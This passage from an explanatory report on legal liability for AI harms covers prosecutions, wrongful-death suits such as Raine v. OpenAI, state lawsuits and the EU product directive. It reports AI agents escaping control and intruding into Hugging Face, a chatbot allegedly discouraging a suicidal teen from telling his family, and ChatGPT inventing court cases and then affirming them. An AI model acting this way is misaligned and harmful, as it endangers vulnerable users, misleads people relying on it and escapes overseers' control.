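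In 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Just Security uses the case to show how hard it is to hold the creators of autonomous technology criminally liable unless they could clearly foresee the harm or disregarded a known risk. But there was evidence that Uber knew about risks. Five days before the crash, a manager had emailed executives to warn that the test cars were regularly having accidents. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one and disabled the vehicle's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

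The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also criticised Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of drivers. These findings came eight months after the prosecutor cleared the company. They might not have justified a charge, since a company can be careless about safety without committing a crime, but the prosecutor could have waited for them.

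Vasquez behaved badly, and it would be wrong to treat the driver as an innocent victim of a "moral crumple zone". But prosecutors could prove one person's inattention with a video and phone records, while Uber's failings came from many decisions by different people, and perhaps no single decision was bad enough to be a crime.

### Recklessness offences

Legislators could close part of the accountability gap by making it a crime to test or release an AI system while consciously ignoring a serious risk that it will cause harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to cause harm. Juries already decide similar questions in cases involving other dangerous products and activities.

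In a California case, two large dogs kept by Marjorie Knoller and her husband killed a neighbour. Just Security recounts that people had repeatedly warned Knoller about the dogs, and that in about 30 earlier incidents the dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control. She kept walking them through her apartment building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's highest court later held that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering another person's life. The earlier incidents mattered because they showed what Knoller knew. Under a recklessness law, a prosecutor could likewise use a developer's record of escaped agents to show what the developer knew, but only the escapes that came before the harm.

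Companies are harder to convict than dog owners. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died when a Ford Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. A new offence might therefore produce few convictions, even where the evidence that a company knew of the danger looks strong.

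A more serious objection is that the threat of prison could discourage useful tests. Companies test models with fewer safeguards to find out what the models can do. If a test that goes wrong might be a crime, some companies will test less and know less about the models they sell. A well-drafted law would therefore punish poor containment and monitoring but still allow companies to run dangerous tests.

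Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence. This is sensible advice, and the records would help investigators find out who decided what. But the records could also become paperwork that protects the company whatever happens, so a court would have to examine whether anyone acted on the analysis.

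Krook would extend criminal liability beyond recklessness. He proposes strict criminal liability for users who run well-known risks, offences for people who knowingly bypass safeguards, and strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm. Strict liability would make convictions easier, but it would also punish people who had taken every reasonable care, the injustice that worried Matthias and Duff. Duff's strict answerability seems a better model, because a developer with a good explanation would escape conviction.

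### Responsible corporate officers

American courts can already convict executives of offences they did not personally commit. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which courts have applied mainly to food and drug safety, a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation but failed to do so can be guilty of a minor offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over a rat-infested warehouse even though he had delegated the cleaning to others.

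The doctrine suits AI development because it assigns responsibility according to authority. Vasquez and the nurse had little control over the systems they worked with, whereas a head of research can usually stop a test. Executives who could be charged personally would also have a strong reason to ask difficult questions before a test began.

The objection is that the doctrine can punish people merely for their position in a company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that the American constitution generally forbids criminal penalties for people who bear no personal blame, so a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoing is not enough. A small fine is less of a constitutional problem than prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers whose eggs had spread salmonella, but it treated them as careless.

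Courts could not simply apply the doctrine to hacking, because the CFAA requires intent. Legislators would have to create a specific duty, such as making a named executive responsible for containing dangerous tests. They would also have to allow a defence for anyone who lacked the power to prevent an escape, because otherwise companies could give the title to somebody junior.

### Charging the company

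Prosecutors can also charge a company. In the United States, a company is usually guilty of a crime only if an employee committed it while acting for the company, and according to Mondaq, the company's guilt depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. An AI agent has no intent that the law can attribute to its owner, so replacing employees with agents could make a company harder to convict, even if its business stayed the same.

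Prosecution is harder when outsiders use a company's product to commit crimes. Just Security compares two American cases. Prosecutors accused the delivery company FedEx of continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after officials had warned it, but dropped the case four days into the trial. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited advertisements for prostitution and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules, and a jury convicted three of the company's executives. Knowing that some customers are criminals is generally not enough for a conviction, but adapting the service to help them can be. Most developers of general-purpose AI look more like FedEx than Backpage.

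Britain has created offences that don't require a guilty executive. Since September 2025 a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by its employees or agents, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. Under a similar offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, the court would examine the organisation's procedures. Such an offence would need careful wording, because the fraud offence still requires a person to commit the fraud.

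A convicted company cannot go to prison, so it would normally pay a fine, with the weaknesses that fines have. A conviction carries more stigma, and the company might lose government contracts. But fear of conviction could make companies hide their mistakes. Anthropic looked for intrusions only after OpenAI had disclosed its own, and two of the three organisations would otherwise not have known that anyone had entered their systems. If disclosing an intrusion had meant confessing to a crime, both companies' lawyers might well have advised them not to disclose it.

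There is good reason to start with concealment when considering criminal charges. Someone who hides an AI agent's escape has chosen to do so, even though nobody may have chosen the escape itself, so criminal intent is much easier to find. Prosecutors never charged Cruise over the dragging of the pedestrian, but they did pursue the false report that followed.

Such an offence works only if companies have a clear duty to report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that state laws in California, New York and Illinois may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four kinds of incident those laws cover involve actual harm, such as physical injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to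 report loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and would give officials power to investigate. They would also keep some reports confidential so that companies have less to fear from making them.

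## Suing for damages

The patient in the hospital case can sue, but cannot prosecute or fine anybody. A civil claim for damages doesn't usually require a guilty mind, and the patient only has to show that each point is more likely true than not. If the claim succeeds, the money goes to the patient.

### The steps of a claim

The patient has to complete four steps, and failing at any one of them ends the claim.

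| Step | What the patient has to show | What makes it hard | Documents that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take care for patients, or sold something that product law covers | The patient never dealt with the company | Sales contracts, marketing aimed at hospitals |
| Breach or defect | A careful company would have put a warning on the screen, or the software was unsafe without one | There are few settled standards, and outsiders cannot inspect the software | Test results, error reports, internal emails |
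| Causation | With a warning, staff would have treated the sepsis in time | The infection, the late test and the nurse's decision also contributed | Logs from that night, records of other patients with missing tests |
| Loss | Kidney damage, costs and suffering | Little, for a physical injury | Medical bills, payslips |

In American courts, each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. The patient's best evidence might be a message in which an engineer suggested a warning and a manager replied that there was no time. It would show that the company knew about the danger and could have reduced it, without anyone having to explain to a jury how the model works. But a judge can dismiss a weak complaint before discovery has gone far, so patients often have to describe a company's failure before they have seen its files.

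A duty of care is usually easy to show when a product injures its intended user. It is harder to show when the victim never used the system. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her after he had long conversations with ChatGPT, faces this difficulty in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The Tumbler Ridge families face it too.

Proving causation may be the hardest step. Suppose earlier treatment saves the kidneys of 40% of patients like this one. Under the traditional rule, the patient gets nothing, because the kidneys would probably have failed anyway. If the figure were 60%, the patient would get full damages. Some American states soften this rule by compensating people for the lost chance.

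Causation is even harder to prove when the system is a chatbot. The same question may get a different answer each time, so even a saved copy of the model may not reproduce what the victim read. A saved copy also couldn't show how a person would have reacted to a different answer.

Damages are harder to claim when an AI system causes no physical harm, because negligence law often does not compensate distress alone or purely financial loss. An applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system would also struggle to prove that they would otherwise have got the job.

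### Negligence, product liability and software

The patient would probably sue the hospital for negligence, and the company for both negligence and product liability. Many product liability claims require only that the product was defective, even if the company was careful.

In California, once an injured person has shown that a product's design caused their injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. That rule could decide a case about an AI model that only its developer can examine properly.

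Product liability claims over AI depend on whether software is a product, a term American courts have traditionally reserved for physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to judge which mushrooms were safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it accepted that an aeronautical chart is a product, because pilots use it like a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one too.

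A chatbot resembles both the book and the compass. The judge in Megan Garcia's case therefore treated Character.AI as a product only where the complaint concerned its design. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write more broadly in *Behind the Curtain* that chatbots are "being treated as products, not speech". If so, families will find it easier to sue. But the Garcia ruling came from one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. If a court decides that a chatbot isn't a product, the family can still sue for negligence.

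### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case as the first of its kind against the company.

Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the Raines alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see the danger he was in and offered to help write a note. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

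The design claim rests largely on OpenAI's written instructions for its models. From 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that promoted or encouraged self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI instead told ChatGPT to give users "a space" to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The Raines argue that OpenAI made these changes to keep people talking. They point out that ChatGPT still refused some requests for copyrighted material outright, so OpenAI knew how to build a refusal.

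This is a clever way to prove a defect, because the safer alternative is the company's own earlier rule. But a flat refusal can also do harm, since somebody who mentions suicide for the first time and gets "I can't answer that" may not try again with anyone else. The 2024 instructions also told ChatGPT to give such users crisis resources and encourage them to seek support. A jury weighing risks against benefits would have to consider how the rules affected other users as well as Adam.

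OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, it told the court that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company complains that the family quoted selectively from his chats and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

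Californian courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The conduct must have played more than a trivial part but need not be the only cause, so Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim. A design that is dangerous mainly to people already at risk can still be defective. The harder question is whether he would have died anyway. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, but they make exceptions, such as when a hospital had a duty to watch over the patient.

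The Raines' lawyers quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide and still die. Altman seems to have reached that figure by multiplying the world's weekly suicides, about 15,000, by the share of people who use ChatGPT, about a tenth. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these deaths, because the calculation would give the same result if the chatbot had no effect or saved lives.

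OpenAI also argues that Adam broke its rules. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's statement that its policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". In a passage quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributes any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Gizmodo reported.

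It is hard for OpenAI to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable, because it had written instructions for what ChatGPT should do when users talk about suicide, and so evidently expected that some would. In California, misuse that a manufacturer should have expected does not usually defeat a product liability claim, though it can reduce the damages.

OpenAI also relies on a clause in its terms that limits its liability. California lets minors cancel most contracts, which weakens such a clause against a 16-year-old. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, written by a sceptic about AI liability before OpenAI replied, warns that a verdict for the Raines could invalidate similar clauses across the industry. That would worry companies that sell harmless software, but it might be the only way for an injured user to have a claim heard.

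### The San Francisco proceedings

More families sued in November 2025, and seven groups of plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. They argued that the lawsuits involved the same product and defendants and would require "terabytes" of data, and that separate judges could issue conflicting rulings. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines and the Adams estate objected.

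On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate twelve cases in San Francisco (San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). He also paused all of them, including the case brought by the Raines, who had sued first, until a coordination judge took over. The pause blocked discovery disputes and challenges to the complaints. OpenAI no longer needed its own request for a pause, which was due later that month.

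Coordinating lawsuits should make discovery much cheaper for families who could not afford it alone, but it cannot settle causation for all of them, because each person harmed had a different history. The Minnesota law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will be decided on causation and will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

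In October 2026, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his death. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The family alleges that over about three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

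If this account is right, OpenAI cannot point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it did in *Raine*. But ruling out the obvious causes doesn't prove that ChatGPT was the cause, since parents and police may not know everything about a teenager. Two other plaintiffs who sued that week, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT brought on psychosis from which they are recovering. They can at least testify about how its answers affected them.

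The proceedings now cover at least 19 lawsuits, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, and the October cases should join them. Murphy's order settled where and how courts would hear the cases. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, was defective or caused anyone's death. When KQED reported on the families on 1 December 2026, they did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, so their accounts of ChatGPT's part in the deaths remain allegations.

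### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can avoid much of the difficulty of proving causation by suing over what OpenAI told the public. If a company advertises an unsafe product as safe, a state can usually sue it for deception without proving that the product killed a particular person.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Four of the suit's ten counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, and the others include negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct".

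On 14 October eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, along with dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent. Nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims, and they could easily disagree.

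California's lawsuit of 16 November concerns the intrusion into Hugging Face, not the deaths. The state wants penalties and also wants the court to end a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights. Public nuisance claims can produce large sums for repair, but slowly. In 2019 three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million towards removing lead paint from Californian homes, 19 years after that lawsuit began. On 12 November, campaign groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies over AI agents that had acted outside human control. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups request a court order but no damages.

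Unlike most families, the states have investigators and can afford a long lawsuit. But civil penalties normally go to the state, as fines do. If a court found OpenAI's safety claims deceptive, it would help the Raines mostly by establishing facts their lawyers could use.

### The EU's new directive

The European Union has tried to make the hardest steps in suing easier with a new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which defined a product as a movable object and did not mention software.

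The new directive lists software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Courts can take account of a system's ability to keep learning after release. A company remains liable for defects caused by its later updates and cannot exclude its liability in its terms of service.

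Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so the rules on evidence may matter most. Once injured people have presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court will presume some of this in certain situations:

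- It presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that they are likely.

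The company can rebut each presumption. If the sepsis patient lived in the EU and the company refused to hand over its test results, the court would presume the software was defective, and the company would have to prove it was safe. The presumption about safety rules will help claimants less at first because the EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, although the older rules on medical devices already apply.

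Under the directive, a company escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a country has removed this defence. Matthias's lift manufacturer might try it, but its own ignorance would not be enough, because the test is what anybody could have discovered. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court ruled against a woman who had followed an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours. The author had meant two to five minutes. A chatbot developer could argue that a harmful answer is more like the newspaper column than faulty software. A family would reply that the defect was in the chatbot's design, which led it to keep giving such answers.

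Governments have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, injured people there cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company. Courts must still interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, and people who lose out because of the delay may have a claim against the state.

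The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have helped people suing for fault under national law, including those suing a system's owner, such as a hospital, bank or employer. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output.

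The withdrawal most hurts people who suffer discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss, which the new product directive does not cover. If a tenant-screening score like Mary Louis's led a European landlord to reject an applicant, the applicant would have to use national law or the EU's rules on data and discrimination, without the help on evidence that the proposal offered. But the proposal was modest. It would have created no new right to compensation, and claimants would still have had to prove fault and show that the system's output had harmed them.

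### English law without a new statute

Britain has not followed the EU. Its Consumer Protection Act of 1987, which implemented the old directive, defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is doubtful whether the Act covers software that people use online. An English claimant might therefore have to rely on negligence.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, thinks existing law can generally deal with harms caused by AI. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's final statement on these harms under the private law of England and Wales. The statement doesn't bind courts, but judges are likely to read it closely because few courts have decided such cases.

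The taskforce considers it "highly likely" that developers or owners would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. They could be liable for a chatbot's answer even if nobody had predicted its exact words.

The taskforce is more lenient about misuse by bad actors. It thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable. This would help OpenAI against many claims over its customers' crimes, but less in a case like *Raine*, where the user was the victim and the company's own software was allegedly flagging his messages.

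An English court can reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault, but it cannot reject the claim entirely for that reason. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), the House of Lords held an employer liable for an engineer's suicide. An automated arm in a car factory had badly injured the engineer, who became depressed and killed himself almost six years later. The court held that his suicide did not break the chain of causation, because the employer's negligence had caused the depression that led to it. A family suing a chatbot developer would still have to prove that the chatbot caused or worsened the illness, and the taskforce's statement does not make that easier.

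### What a court can give

A court can make a company answer questions it would rather avoid. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted documents (California Attorney General). In a lawsuit, a judge can order the company to hand over more and punish it for refusing. Employees who lie under oath risk prosecution. A judge ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats.

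If a case reaches judgement, the court also decides what happened and whether it was wrong, questions that Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge left open. It can enforce an award of damages by seizing the assets of a company that doesn't pay. No other response to AI harm reliably combines all three. A court also fits Bovens's definition of a forum better than a journalist or an ethics board does, and it gives victims a part in the proceedings, which most regulators' investigations don't.

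Most people who sue get only some of this. Adam Raine's parents had been in court for more than 15 months by the end of November 2026. Cost keeps many others from suing. American lawyers often work for about a third of what their client wins, so a claim worth $50,000 would bring the lawyer about $17,000, which might not pay for an expert to examine the model. In England, a claimant who loses usually has to pay some of the other side's costs as well. Cases about a death attract lawyers, but a case about a wrongly rejected loan application usually doesn't unless thousands of applicants can sue together.

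Discovery also exposes the private lives of victims and their families. OpenAI's lawyers asked the Raines for a list of the people who attended Adam's memorial and copies of the eulogies, according to press reports in October 2025. OpenAI may need some evidence of this kind, because it cannot test whether something else caused Adam's death without asking about the rest of his life. But a grieving family might well drop a good claim to avoid such requests. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported a similar dispute over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the homes of teenagers who sued social media companies.

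Settling a case removes much of the value of taking it to court. Only about one in a hundred civil cases in American federal courts reaches a trial. Families may have very good reasons to settle, since they get the money sooner and avoid the risk of losing. But when the terms are secret, as in Garcia's case, the next family has to prove everything again. Judges could help by refusing to seal evidence about a continuing danger, even when they let the parties keep the amount secret.

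### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

Victims who sue benefit from finding out in discovery what a company knew, so companies have a reason to write less down. VandeHei and Allen write, "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They expect companies' lawyers to press for fewer warnings, because evidence that a company foresaw a danger helps prove liability, and evidence that it went ahead anyway can lead to punitive damages.

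The family in *Raine* is already using OpenAI's safety disclosures against it. With its GPT-5 model, OpenAI published results from a more realistic test that used long conversations instead of single questions. GPT-4o had scored 100% on the old test for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but scored 73.5% on the new one. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The family's lawyers cite both documents to argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o badly and hidden a known flaw. They treat the blog post as an admission, but elsewhere dismiss the same explanation as a distraction from the decision to drop the refusal rule.

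OpenAI was right to publish the better test, because other developers can learn from the result and parents need to know that the safeguards weaken. But a company lawyer reading that complaint might conclude that OpenAI should not have published it. California has likewise used OpenAI's many years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was foreseeable.

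Fixing a problem also carries some risk. Federal courts do not allow later safety measures as proof of fault, but *Raine* is in a California state court. California's highest court held in 1974 that the state's version of this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. The Raines' lawyers could therefore try to use OpenAI's later changes as evidence that a safer design was possible.

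Keeping quiet is also risky. A company that knows of a danger can be liable for failing to warn its customers, or for deception if it reassures them. Deception is the main charge in the eight states' lawsuits. VandeHei and Allen also report the view that frank companies may do better in court, since they can argue that they spoke openly about the dangers and tried to reduce them. That defence works only for a company that acted on its warnings. Publishing its engineers' concern would have helped the sepsis company if it had also put a warning on the screen.

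The threat to candour is probably greatest inside companies. Customers and regulators notice when a company stops publishing test results, but nobody outside notices when an engineer raises a concern by phone instead of by email, or a manager cancels a test that might produce an embarrassing result.

Aviation law offers a partial solution. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash, but they can generally use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI could keep an independent investigator's conclusions out of court while leaving the logs and test results available to victims. Protecting companies' internal messages as well would go too far. Engineers might write more freely, but the patient would lose the message proving that the company knew about the missing blood tests.

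## Dividing responsibility among developers, owners and users

A patient who proves every step of a claim may still have to wait while the company and the hospital argue about which of them should pay. If the court assigns most of the fault to someone with no money, the patient may never receive most of the damages.

### Four principles

People who write about liability often appeal to four principles, which point to different parties in the hospital case.

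| Principle | Reason for it | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the risk | Whoever can reduce a danger should have a reason to do it | The company for how the software treats missing tests, the hospital for the four-hour wait |
| Ability to foresee it | Blaming people for what they could not have known is unfair | The company, whose engineers knew about the flaw |
| Benefit from the activity | Whoever profits from a risk should not leave others with its costs | The company, which earns a fee, and the hospital, which saves staff time |
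| Ability to bear or insure the cost | A loss that ruins one person is small when thousands share it | The company or the hospital's insurer, but never the nurse |

The Californian judge Roger Traynor relied on the last of these principles in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. He argued that an injury can overwhelm the person who suffers it, while a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers.

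In simple cases, the principles all assign responsibility to the same party. Google, for example, designed its AI Overviews, runs them, benefits from them and can afford to pay for harm they cause. In many other cases, the principles conflict. A student who publishes a dangerous model may have foreseen exactly how criminals would use it but have no money to compensate victims. A hospital's insurer can pay almost any claim but has no control over what happens on the ward.

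Several parties often have enough control to prevent the same harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. Suppose 300 hospitals use the sepsis model. The company could put a warning on every screen for $200,000, while the hospitals would have to spend $20,000 each, or $6 million in total, to build their own. The company should therefore add the warning. The hospitals are better placed to test the model on their own patients, because they have the records and the company doesn't.

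Control and foreseeability seem the best guides to each party's duties, as they were for judging the neutrality defence. Benefit and ability to pay are more useful for deciding who should cover a loss when everyone has been careful, or when the person at fault has run out of money. Wealth should not decide who was careless, because a court using that test would find a rich company such as Google careless however it had behaved.

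### What developers owe

Developers control the design and usually know most about how it fails, so they should test the system, warn people about its weaknesses, monitor it after release and correct it. The tests should cover ordinary mishaps such as a late blood test. Warnings should reach the people who have to act on them, so putting them deep in a manual isn't enough. The developer should do the monitoring because a company that hears from 300 hospitals can see a pattern, while a hospital with one strange case can't tell whether it was a fluke. Once the company finds a flaw, it should tell every customer, including those who haven't complained.

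Developers that sell to other businesses may argue, as SafeRent did, that their customers make the decisions. *Mobley v. Workday* tests that argument in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

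In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let much of Mobley's case against Workday go ahead. American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and Mobley alleged that employers had given Workday the job of rejecting applicants. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only sorts candidates according to the employer's instructions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) says the company "was held liable", but Lin decided only that the claim could continue, assuming Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025 she let him invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

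Treating Workday as an agent would add a defendant without releasing the employers, which seems sensible because Workday and the employers control different things. An employer sees its own rejections, but Workday could compare results across thousands of employers and notice if older applicants were rejected more often. The employer sets the job requirements and can interview people the software rejects. If an employer sets a discriminatory rule, it bears most of the fault. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US government claim that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

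Under a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027, courts will decide how much of the fault lies with an automated system's developer and how much with its owner. The rule covers claims under the state's discrimination law over important decisions that the system materially influenced (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Applicants may need evidence from both companies, since each will have a reason to blame the other.

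### What owners owe

The owner decides what the system is for, so it should choose uses that suit the system, even if that means turning down a product that works well elsewhere. It should also supervise the system through staff who have the time and authority to overrule it, and keep records of what the system did and how staff responded. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require owners of high-risk systems to do much of this, including keeping logs for at least six months. An owner that substantially modifies such a system, or puts its own name on it, will also take on the developer's duties.

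An owner that does all this may still harm someone. The security expert Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that employs people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in them, and it has to honour contracts that its representatives sign. If the company could avoid these obligations by blaming faulty AI, it would have a reason to replace its staff with software even where the software did worse. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reached a similar result by treating Air Canada's chatbot as part of the airline's website.

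Employers are normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if they hired, trained and supervised that employee well. If this rule, called vicarious liability, applied to AI, a hospital would be liable when a model gave a patient a score that would be careless coming from a junior doctor. The patient would not have to find out which manager should have tested the model.

The comparison with employees has some gaps. A court judges an employee by what a reasonable person would have done in the same job. That standard works for a chatbot that answers customers' questions, but not for a risk score that no person could calculate. Employers can also escape liability when employees do something unconnected with their work, so if an agent did something bizarre, its owner might argue that the act was not part of its job. If courts accepted that argument easily, owners would escape liability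 when their agents were hardest to control.

An AI system gets most of its behaviour from the developer, whereas employers train much of their own staff. Hilbert points out that the law of agency applies easily to the owner but may not apply to the developer that trained the system. An owner that pays the victim should therefore be able to recover money from a developer that was at fault. Nguyen and colleagues expect owners and developers to settle this in their contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI may do so, but a dentist who subscribes to a booking assistant has to accept whatever terms the developer offers.

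Agents that act for consumers make it harder to identify the owner. Visa and OpenAI are building agents that can make purchases, and Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility when its agent buys something the customer didn't want. If responsibility follows control, the companies should pay when the agent ignored a clear instruction. A customer who approved the purchase and then changed their mind would have a weaker claim.

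### What users owe

Often only users know what they asked for and what they mean to do with the answer. They should check what they rely on when a mistake could hurt someone, and not misuse the system.

Courts have enforced the duty to check most visibly against lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did his research with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. When Schwartz asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT replied that it was. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, but Schwartz and a colleague at first stood by them. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel said that lawyers may use reliable AI tools for help but must make sure their filings are accurate.

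In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing a brief full of invented quotations. The opposing lawyers also had a duty to read the brief, and the court refused to award their side legal fees because they had not noticed that the quotations were fake.

A strict duty to check citations is fair to lawyers because they are trained to do it, can do it in minutes and know that the court and the client depend on them. The nurse in the hospital case had no way to see that a test was missing, and Moffatt had no reason to suspect an airline's own website. A user's duty should therefore grow with their expertise, how easily they can check and the danger to others.

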